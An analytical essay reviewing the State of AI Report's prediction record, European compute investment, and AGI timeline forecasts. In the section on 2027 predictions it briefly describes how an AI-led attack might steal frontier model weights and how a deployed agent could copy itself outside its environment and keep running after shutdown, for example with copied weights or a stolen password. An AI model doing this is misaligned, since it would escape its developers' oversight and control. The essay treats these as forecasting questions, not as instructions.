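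Yet a model can lag far behind and still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. This supports Benaich, who wants Europe to get through a cutoff and doesn't ask it to match the leading labs in every task.

Cyber defense is a harder case for him. A ministry can translate documents with last year's model, but a security team may need one as capable as the attacker's. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* points out that countries may still want assured access to frontier AI for a few demanding purposes, even if open models meet their other needs. For those purposes, Europe would need the bargaining power to secure access more than it would need a fallback.

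Powered land could be one, because American companies are short of data center capacity. But Benaich concedes that Europe first has to make its energy prices and planning permission competitive. Bargaining would also require European countries to act together. Stanford FSI suggests that middle powers could pool their purchasing power to support an alternative to American and Chinese technology, but it warns that Washington might respond by offering deals to individual countries. A good offer would give a country a reason to leave the group.

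### American budgets and European gigafactories

Benaich contrasts the $733 billion that four American hyperscalers plan to invest this year with the EU's initial €1 billion for "gigafactories", which are large AI computing centers. If a euro is worth $1.15, the American figure is about 640 times as large. He warns that the two figures measure different things and that the EU program doesn't represent all European investment.

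The ratio is nearly meaningless because the two figures cover such different things. The American figure is one year of worldwide investment by private companies, and not all of it is for AI. Some of it may pay for data centers in Europe. The €1 billion is only the first public contribution to a plan that seeks up to €10 billion from governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. The American figure is still about 21 times the full €30 billion, which Europe would spend over several years. Two thirds of the European money also depends on investors who might prefer to put it elsewhere.

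European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave the same total at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, saying that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). This appears to be the plan Benaich describes, not additional money. It comes to about €4.3 billion per site, roughly the size of the average American project that local opposition stopped in the third quarter. Von der Leyen also said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, but that figure is an estimate of need, which is an even earlier stage than a pledge.

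At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026) that the envoy also wants to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. Because the target is a share, Europe will have to expand its capacity faster than the rest of the world to reach it.

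## Past predictions graded, and eight new ones

Benaich ends each edition with up to ten predictions for roughly the next twelve months. In the following edition, he grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason.

*State of AI Report* (2026) defines a partial as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. For example, the event may have been smaller than predicted, or a different company may have caused it. Lee notes that all of a prediction's conditions count, not just the easiest. Benaich (2025) explains in *State of AI Report 2025* that keeping every condition ensures the grading tests the actual claim rather than a loose match with its theme.

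Air Street grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". But it publishes the wording, grade and reason for every prediction, so readers can dispute individual grades.

### The record since 2018

Benaich and his co-authors have graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

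| Year of prediction | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

The 2025 predictions have the lowest strict hit rate of any year, but they score slightly higher than 2018's if partly correct predictions get half credit. Three were wrong, the same number as in each of the previous three years, but more were only partly right, probably because most combined two or more claims.

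Ten predictions are also too few to show that Benaich's forecasting got worse. Of the earlier predictions, 53% came fully true. At that rate, a set of ten would produce two hits or fewer about 4% of the time, and one result that bad among eight sets isn't very surprising.

The same problem affects Air Street's analysis by topic, which covers the first 59 predictions. With half credit, industry predictions scored 75%, research 63%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. Air Street concludes that it is better at predicting what AI builders will do than what governments and dealmakers will do within a year. That is plausible, but the two weak topics had only four predictions each. Changing one miss to a hit would raise either topic to 63%, the same as research.

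Many of the misses came true later. In 2018, for instance, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China. This was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Air Street rightly still counts such predictions as misses, because many predictions would come true eventually if they had no deadline.

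### Why a hit rate doesn't measure skill

A hit rate doesn't take into account how likely each predicted event was. It ranks a forecaster who gets nine out of ten near-certainties right, which is a bad result, far above one who gets three right out of ten events that each had a 10% chance, which is a very good result.

Air Street similarly defends its record by saying that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, so nobody should compare it with a coin flip. But some of its correct predictions were that little would change. One was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the highest figure in the grading was 1.45 million. Another was that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position. These count as much as the 2020 prediction that transformers, then used mainly for language models, would take over image recognition.

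The usual solution is to state a probability *p* for each event and then calculate

(*p* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average over many events is the Brier score, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

Nobody can calculate this for Benaich, because he gives no probabilities. But *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, recorded the probabilities that two AI models gave to his ten predictions for the following year. Based on the published grades, and counting only full hits, GPT-5-Pro would have scored about 0.16 and Claude Sonnet 0.13. GPT-5-Pro's probabilities added up to 3.1 expected hits, and two predictions came true, so the 20% hit rate probably reflects how bold the predictions were as much as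 Benaich's judgment.

### The ten predictions from 2025

The grades and reasons below come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which also contains the full scorecard.

| Prediction | Grade | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and spending on AI-agent advertising reaches $5 billion | Miss | Neither figure established |
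| A major lab returns to open-weight frontier models to please the US administration | Hit | Poolside and Nvidia released weights, and Reflection promised to |
| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Several groups reported discoveries, but experts didn't agree on their importance |
| A deepfake or agent attack triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | Partial | The UN Security Council took up AI risks, but not because of an attack |
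| A game that AI generates in real time is the year's most-watched on Twitch | Miss | Conventional games held the top five places |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | Discussion, but no new doctrine |
| A film made largely with AI wins major audience praise and causes a backlash | Partial | A short film won a public vote, and a cinema chain then declined to show it after a backlash |
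| A Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 led Arena's web development ranking in July |
| Opposition to data centers sweeps the US and sways some 2026 elections | Partial | The opposition came, but the elections hadn't happened yet |
| Trump bans state AI laws by executive order, and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial | An order against state laws, but no such ruling |

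Grading the open-weight prediction as a hit looks generous. The prediction was about a major lab and frontier models, and the LessWrong post counted at most five labs as major. Poolside, the first example Air Street gives, is also one of Benaich's investments. Air Street points out that major labs supported American open-weight models, but that doesn't show that anyone released weights to please the administration. A partial grade would have been easier to defend, and would have left the 2025 predictions with one hit in ten.

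Grading the prediction about Chinese AI as correct is easier to justify. Kimi K3 led a ranking for one kind of task, not the overall ranking, but the prediction required only a lead on a major leaderboard.

### Agent shopping fell far short

In September 2025, a month before Benaich made the shopping prediction, OpenAI started letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites a Salesforce estimate that AI and agents influenced $262 billion of online sales worldwide that holiday season, about 20% of the total.

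That figure includes people who asked a chatbot for advice and then bought the product themselves. Benaich's prediction counts only purchases an agent completed, which were still a small fraction of sales. Retailers have a reason to blur the difference, so his narrow definition of the threshold helped.

For a retailer with $100 billion in online sales, 5% would be $5 billion. The grading cites the founder of the company Instinct, who reported about $1 billion in annual transactions. EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* (2026) forecasts $19.74 billion in sales through all AI platforms this year, about 4% less than it expected in December 2025. Shoppers are more comfortable letting AI research products than buy them. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, drew the same distinction in September, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic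 Payments Haven’t* (2026).

Their caution seems reasonable. In November, Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who hadn't said everything they needed. The models had to ask the right questions and buy nothing if no product was suitable. They failed 42.8% of attempts, and even the best ones failed 17.8%.

The prediction therefore clearly missed. Lee considers it the most useful of the ten, because its threshold shows that agent shopping exists but is still small. The advertising half was less well designed, because no public tracker of spending on AI-agent advertising existed. If a retailer had reported 6%, Benaich might have been unable to choose between a hit and a partial.

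### The data center grade came before the election

Benaich made his prediction about data centers on 9 October 2025 and graded it on 8 October 2026, before the midterm elections on 3 November. He could therefore confirm the opposition to data centers but not its effect on the election results. "Unresolved" would have been a more accurate grade than "partial", but the scorecard doesn't include that grade.

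It also isn't obvious what would have settled the question. According to State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, good evidence would be a campaign ad, debate, poll, candidate's platform or post-election analysis showing that an AI infrastructure project "materially shaped" a 2026 race. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* mentions October debates in Georgia where candidates for governor and attorney general faced scrutiny over their connections to data center projects. A debate shows that the issue mattered to the campaign, but not that it changed the result.

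Georgia's 2025 elections show how hard this is to establish. Two challengers won more than 62% of the vote and unseated members of the commission that regulates utilities, after campaigns about power bills and data centers. Some of their voters were presumably angry about their bills, whatever the cause. To separate that anger from opposition to data centers, researchers could compare how votes shifted near proposed data centers and in similar places that had none, or ask voters for their reasons.

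Voters later opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure in November, but the prediction seems to be about races between candidates. If Benaich decided that the measures count, 2025 would have three hits and a strict rate of 30%. The grade is still a partial, although *The Calls We Got Right* lists the prediction as a success.

### An older hit that looks like a partial

In 2021, the report predicted that a model with a tenth of the leading model's parameters would match its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing what is in a photo. The leading model had 2.44 billion parameters and got 90.88% of the images right. The report counts the prediction as a hit because Google's MaxViT "almost matched" this accuracy, with 89.53% and 475 million parameters.

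MaxViT met neither condition. It had about a fifth of the parameters, not a tenth, and made 15% more errors. Air Street now defines a partial as a threshold that a model approached but didn't cross, as happened here.

Three other early hits are questionable. A 2021 prediction that AI agents using transformers would surpass people in rich game worlds counts as a hit because two models "make progress in this direction". A 2020 prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters counts because Microsoft showed it could train models that large. A 2023 prediction that a big AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips became a hit after the 2024 deck broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". Counting all four as partials would lower the strict rate from 48% to 42% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 54%.

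Air Street has graded its recent predictions more strictly, which may be part of why 2025 looks worse than the early years. The LessWrong post calls the grades for the 2024 predictions "tough but fair" and quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought Air Street could have given itself seven or eight out of ten instead of five.

The broadened wording also conflicts with Air Street's rule that it never edits a prediction after publication, and there may be other changes. The post quotes last year's prediction about Trump as "an unconstitutional executive order", with no mention of the Supreme Court. It also reports a "no" for two 2024 predictions, one about foreign investment in American labs and one about the EU's AI Act, but the scorecard now lists both as partials. The post may just have shortened the wording and the grades. If Air Street turned two misses into partials, the 2024 score rose from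 50% to 60%, counting each partial as half.

### Four predictions that an announcement could settle

Benaich has made nine predictions for the year to October 2027, including the arrival of AGI. The scorecard still lists all of them as open. Lee sorted them by how easily outsiders could grade them from public information, and rated four as easy.

**Visa or Mastercard introduces a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents.** A shopper might ask an agent for running shoes under $100, and the agent might buy a pair for $140. The shopper authorized the agent but not this purchase, so the shopper, the bank, the shop or the agent's developer has to bear the loss. The prediction counts as correct only if a rule specifies who bears it. Card companies publish their rules, so anyone could check.

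In June, Visa announced that ChatGPT could pay with customers' cards, but only at approved retailers, with spending limits and mandatory approval (Global News, *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers*, 2026). Approval avoids much of the liability problem, because a shopper who has approved the $140 can hardly blame the agent. By the fall, Visa and Mastercard were competing to set standards for agent payments (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). But in November, a panel at a bankers' conference was still discussing liability. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A rule within a year seems quite possible, since the card companies want people to use agents and someone has to pay for the agents' mistakes.

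**A US regulator or exchange blames an unusual stock move on small investors' AI agents placing similar orders.** If many small investors use agents built on the same model, the agents may react to the same news in the same way. If 100,000 agents each sold $2,000 of one company's shares within minutes, the $200 million in sales would be enough to move the share prices of many smaller companies.

An official finding would settle this prediction, but regulators would first have to work out which orders came from agents. An order placed through a customer's brokerage account may look the same whether a person or an agent placed it. After American shares plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, so a finding on a similar event in the summer of 2027 could easily come too late for the grading. In December 2026 the scorecard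 listed no such finding.

**A US state requires businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents.** A customer could then tell an agent to cancel a gym membership, and the gym couldn't insist on a phone call. A law about cancellations alone would presumably count as partially correct, because the prediction also mentions claims. State laws are public, so checking is easy, although Benaich doesn't specify whether a bill must be signed or only pass the legislature.

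The word "agent" in existing laws could cause confusion. California already lets people authorize an agent to make certain privacy requests for them, but the law defines an agent as a person or business, not software. Any new law would have to let a business check that the customer sent the agent, or fraudsters could cancel other people's insurance. The prediction was still open in December, and most state legislatures don't begin their 2027 sessions until January.

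**US labs officially launch frontier cyberdefense products.** Benaich writes that he doesn't "see any other way around this". A launch would be public, and the plural "labs" means at least two would have to take part.

This prediction was already close to true when he made it. Anthropic had introduced a tool in February that finds and fixes flaws in code, and had given selected security companies access to Mythos Preview. The grade may therefore depend on whether a program for selected customers counts as an official launch. The prediction is probably the safest of the eight, but if correct, it would improve the record as much as a correct prediction that someone will steal a frontier model.

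### Two incidents that might stay secret

**An attack led by AI steals all the weights of a leading lab's closed frontier model.** Stealing only some of the weights wouldn't count, nor would distillation. Investigators would also need to know whether people or AI made the decisions in the attack.

The lab is in the best position to confirm a theft, but it may not notice one and has reasons to keep quiet about it. The size of the files helps the defenders a little, because at one byte per weight, copying a model as large as Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than six hours, during which the lab could notice the traffic. If the thieves published the weights, outsiders could run them and compare the answers with the real model's, but if the thieves kept the weights private, the prediction could come true without anyone being able to grade it.

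The July attack shows that parts of this are possible, since the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. But they downloaded data and code from Hugging Face, not a closed frontier model.

**A deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps working after its original instance is shut down.** The word "deployed" seems to exclude agents in a test, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents ran code on other companies' servers, but that isn't the same as copying themselves there.

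Benaich doesn't define what an agent has to copy. An agent built on an open-weight model could copy the weights and the harness to a rented server, where the developer couldn't switch the copy off. An agent built on a closed model might copy only its harness and notes, and use a stolen password to keep calling the same model. That copy would continue the original's work, but the developer could stop it by blocking the password. The prediction is much easier to fulfill if a copy without the weights counts.

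The evidence would be in the records of the customer, the developer and the company that owns the new server. Outsiders would usually learn of it only if one of the three published its records. As of December, Air Street still listed the prediction as open.

### Two predictions that need an experiment

**After a month of working for customers, an agent fails half as often on new tasks, without an upgrade to its model.** Benaich calls this a practical measure of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. The tasks have to be new because an agent can improve on repeated work just by remembering its earlier answers.

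A convincing test would give the same new tasks to the experienced agent and to a fresh copy of it. If only the experienced one improved, neither easier tasks nor a better harness could explain the difference. The test would also need many tasks. If an agent failed 20 of 100 tasks and later 10 of a different 100, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from almost zero to 20 percentage points.

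Customers and developers have the data for such a test, but Lee points out that companies measure failure differently, which makes any result hard for outsiders to judge. Benaich also needs to say what counts as an upgrade. If the agent's weights change every night as it learns from its work, a skeptic could call that 30 small upgrades. If only the harness changes, halving the failures may be difficult. In the study of GLM-5.1, going from a bare harness to the best one reduced failures by 27%, and that improvement came from people redesigning the harness, not from an agent's month of experience.

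**An AI team that sets its own agenda does better model research than a human-led team with the same time and computing power.** To test this, a lab could give two teams the same starting model, chips and deadline, and agree beforehand on how to compare the results. The human-led team should also be allowed to use AI, as labs now do. Otherwise the test would show only that AI does better than people working without it.

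One contest wouldn't be enough, because a single lucky idea could decide it. But each repetition would use expensive chips and weeks of researchers' time. An outside evaluator such as METR could referee the contests if the lab gave it access.

The closest result so far is Claude Opus 5.5's win over the human experts in TasteVal, but people chose the problems, so the model didn't set its own agenda.

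## The prediction of AGI in 2027

The last of Benaich's nine predictions is just "AGI 2027". The scorecard lists it under research and gives no definition of AGI and no probability. Each of the other eight predicts an event, such as a new rule or a theft. In the web version, Lee found only a one-line explanation that AI is progressing so fast that Benaich expects AGI in 2027, and a general warning that the predictions are expectations to revisit, not observed results.

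The deadline is also unclear. The State of AI Report 2026 makes nine predictions for the twelve months after publication, which end in early October 2027, but "2027" suggests the whole calendar year. AGI in November 2027 would arrive in the right year, but probably after the next edition had graded the prediction.

Benaich's launch essay presents three of the nine predictions but doesn't mention the one about AGI. Korean coverage gave it more attention. PyTorchKR put "AGI 2027" in the headline of its 2 November walk-through. In the title of a 13 November commentary, Lee asks whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction. Lee's main objection is the lack of a definition of AGI.

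Others had chosen 2027 before Benaich. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* (2025), "AGI in 2027" was a common phrase in Silicon Valley until people began backing away from it in June 2025. Benaich revived the date after a year of unusually fast progress.

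### What a year without a probability can mean

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their scenario "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was the year they considered most likely when they published the scenario, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never. The median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. "AGI 2027" could be short for this forecast or for one that gives 2027 a 90% chance, and a company deciding whether to hire for a five-year project would want to know which.

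### The case for 2027

Benaich doesn't argue for the prediction, but his essay contains the material for a fairly strong case:

1. Models master tests within months that researchers meant to last for years, and agents are spreading from programming to other office work.
2. AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, as Anthropic's research index shows.
3. Better models therefore arrive sooner, and many of today's weaknesses will be "learned away".
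4. Revenue and investment are growing fast enough to pay for all this.
5. If this continues, AI will match people across most mental work by the end of 2027.

The evidence for faster progress has become stronger since October. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, the 15 months from October 2026 to the end of 2027 would bring as much progress as 30 months used to.

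The case for AGI in 2027 doesn't require sustained and fully autonomous self-improvement, which Benaich acknowledges nobody has yet demonstrated. If AGI was less than two and a half years away at the old pace, researchers and AI working together at twice that pace could reach it in time.

### Where the case is weakest

The first step relies on tests that favor AI. Models improve fastest at work a computer can check, such as code and formal proofs, but much office work can't be checked this way. Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work in November, and none met its standard for employees. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reviews the year's evidence, including the explosion in revenue, a breakthrough in mathematics, and AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

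People also get better at a job by doing it. Benaich predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate after a month of customer work, which suggests that agents can't yet reliably improve this way. If AGI has to be able to learn a job as an employee does, this more modest prediction probably has to come true before the AGI prediction can.

Even if funding continues, the labs could choose to slow down, as OpenAI did twice this year. Benaich discusses the debate over slowing down at some length but doesn't make his prediction conditional on its outcome.

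The last step of the argument has the largest gap. Lee finds plenty of evidence that AI is progressing quickly, but none that connects this speed to AGI. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how much more progress AGI requires, and nobody knows that.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to forecast when a milestone narrower than AGI, the Automated Coder, will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecast uses METR's *time horizon*, which measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level.

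In April, Kokotajlo estimated that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a year. He had previously estimated three years, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that the time horizon doubles every four months. Reducing the required task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so at a steady pace this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

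A rough calculation shows how fast AI would have to improve for AGI to arrive in 2027. According to Lee, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview version of Mythos in May. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, by the end of 2027. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours by then, it would have to double roughly every two months. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration makes growth about twice as fast conceivable, but there would be no room for delay.

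Even this would only automate coding, and the threshold is a guess. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

### Can anyone grade it?

The State of AI Report says that every prediction should contain a named event, a threshold and a deadline. "AGI 2027" names an event and has an ambiguous deadline, but it has no threshold. On the same page, Air Street says it counts late successes as misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

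Lee considers the AGI prediction the only one of the nine that nobody can grade. A year from now, some people will say AGI is already here, others will say it is still far away, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong.

Lee also argues that leaving AGI undefined may be the more honest choice, because people disagree on what AGI is and the choice of definition largely decides when it arrives. Under a loose enough definition, AGI is already here, while under a strict one it is much further off. Lee adds that the prediction may be more a declaration for the report's tenth year than a measurement, so holding it to a scoring rule may be excessive.

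The first part of this defense is right about definitions, but Benaich will still have to decide what AGI means when he grades the prediction, and by then he will know what the models can do. He could have named two definitions and given a probability for each. He could also have used a test like the "Turing-AGI Test" that the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), in which an AI would have to do several days of computer work as well as a skilled person does. Air Street doesn't edit predictions after publication, but Benaich could still publish his grading criteria, and the grade will be more credible the earlier he does so.

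A prediction without clear criteria may be hard to grade. In 2018, the report predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion, with no major alternatives appearing. The State of AI Report scorecard shows that this was graded "partial" a year later, with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

Forecasts with numbers are more useful, even when they turn out wrong, because readers can see how far off they were. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July after more data came in. At 65%, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

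### What other forecasters expect

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the change to METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If the estimate is right, AI is already accelerating AI research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's earliest, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group wrote the update quickly and warns that the modeling may contain errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

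Two of Google DeepMind's founders have also given dates. One of them, Shane Legg, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg has used the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) takes this to mean 2028 or 2029. Hassabis says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which an AI would learn only what people knew in 1911 and then have to derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

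The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, meaning that AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert.

The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records). Lee summarizes its spring survey.

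| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | 25 November | AI that can do what people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
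| LEAP experts | 20 April to 11 May | AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May | The same | Median of 2047 |

The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it has arrived, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and their overall median is later than 2050.

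In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the opposite extreme from Benaich and ruled out AGI in both 2026 and 2027. His reasons included the unreliability of language models and diminishing returns from making them larger. The past year's progress fits poorly with diminishing returns. On its own, his forecast would be as hard to grade as Benaich's, but Marcus also keeps a list, drawn up with Miles Brundage, of specific tasks that AI has yet to master.

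### Disagreement about words and about speed

Legg and Hassabis may agree about the technology. In 2027, an AI could do everything an ordinary person can do at a desk, then take another year or two to match the best scientists. Both forecasts would then be right, but only Legg would say that AGI had arrived in 2027.

The AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree about how fast AI will progress. Both forecasts concern AI that surpasses human experts, and Erdil gives a lower probability despite allowing a year longer. Some of the difference could come from the wording, since Erdil's figure is for AI that surpasses experts through an intelligence explosion. But Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation also suggests much slower progress.

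LEAP's strict definition can't be the main reason for its late date, although Lee says it is. The AI Futures Project requires an AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than LEAP's requirement of beating a top-10% expert at 90% of them, yet the AI Futures Project's forecast is decades earlier. LEAP's limit on cost is stricter, but it would add little delay if prices keep falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI has measured. If an AI cost 1,000 times as much as a person, its cost would have to fall 200-fold to meet LEAP's limit, which would take about two years at that rate.

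LEAP's members also answered before most of this year's evidence appeared, including METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November. The AI Futures Project changed its views considerably between August and November, and some LEAP members may have too.

The panel seems to have been too cautious even in the spring. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. METR's measurement of 3.1 hours came on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so most of the growth both groups expected for the year had already happened.

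*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI in his sense would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Todd's rule comes from short-term forecasts and may not hold over several years, but it is a reason to doubt both a prediction of 2050 and a confident prediction of 2027.

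### One imagined AI, three verdicts

Suppose that on 31 December 2027, the best available AI has these abilities:

- It can learn and do almost any office job as well as a typical employee.
- It beats a top-10% expert at 75% of non-physical work for less than five times the cost of a person. It also does so at another 15%, but for 20 times the cost. Experts remain better at the last 10%.
- A version that has learned only what people knew in 1911 can't derive general relativity.

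| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Yes | It can do what people typically can |
| LEAP's | No | It meets the cost limit for only 75% of the work, not 90% |
| Hassabis's, judged by the Einstein Test | No | It can't derive the theory |

An AI could come to count as AGI under LEAP's definition by getting cheaper, without becoming any more capable. If the cost of the expensive tasks fell from 20 times a person's to five times, the share would rise from 75% to 90%. Epoch AI measured prices falling 47% per quarter. At that rate, the drop would take just over two quarters, so the same AI would count as AGI by the summer of 2028. It would still fail the Einstein Test at the lower price, as presumably would nearly every living physicist.

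Lee prefers to judge AGI by how far it has become part of people's lives, including how much they delegate to it, whether they trust it and whether they could go back to living without it. An AI released in December 2027 could hardly meet that standard by the end of the month, however capable it is.

Benaich could justify grading the prediction as a hit for this imagined AI under Legg's definition and as a miss under Hassabis's. Under LEAP's definition, he could also grade it as partial, since the AI came close to the threshold.
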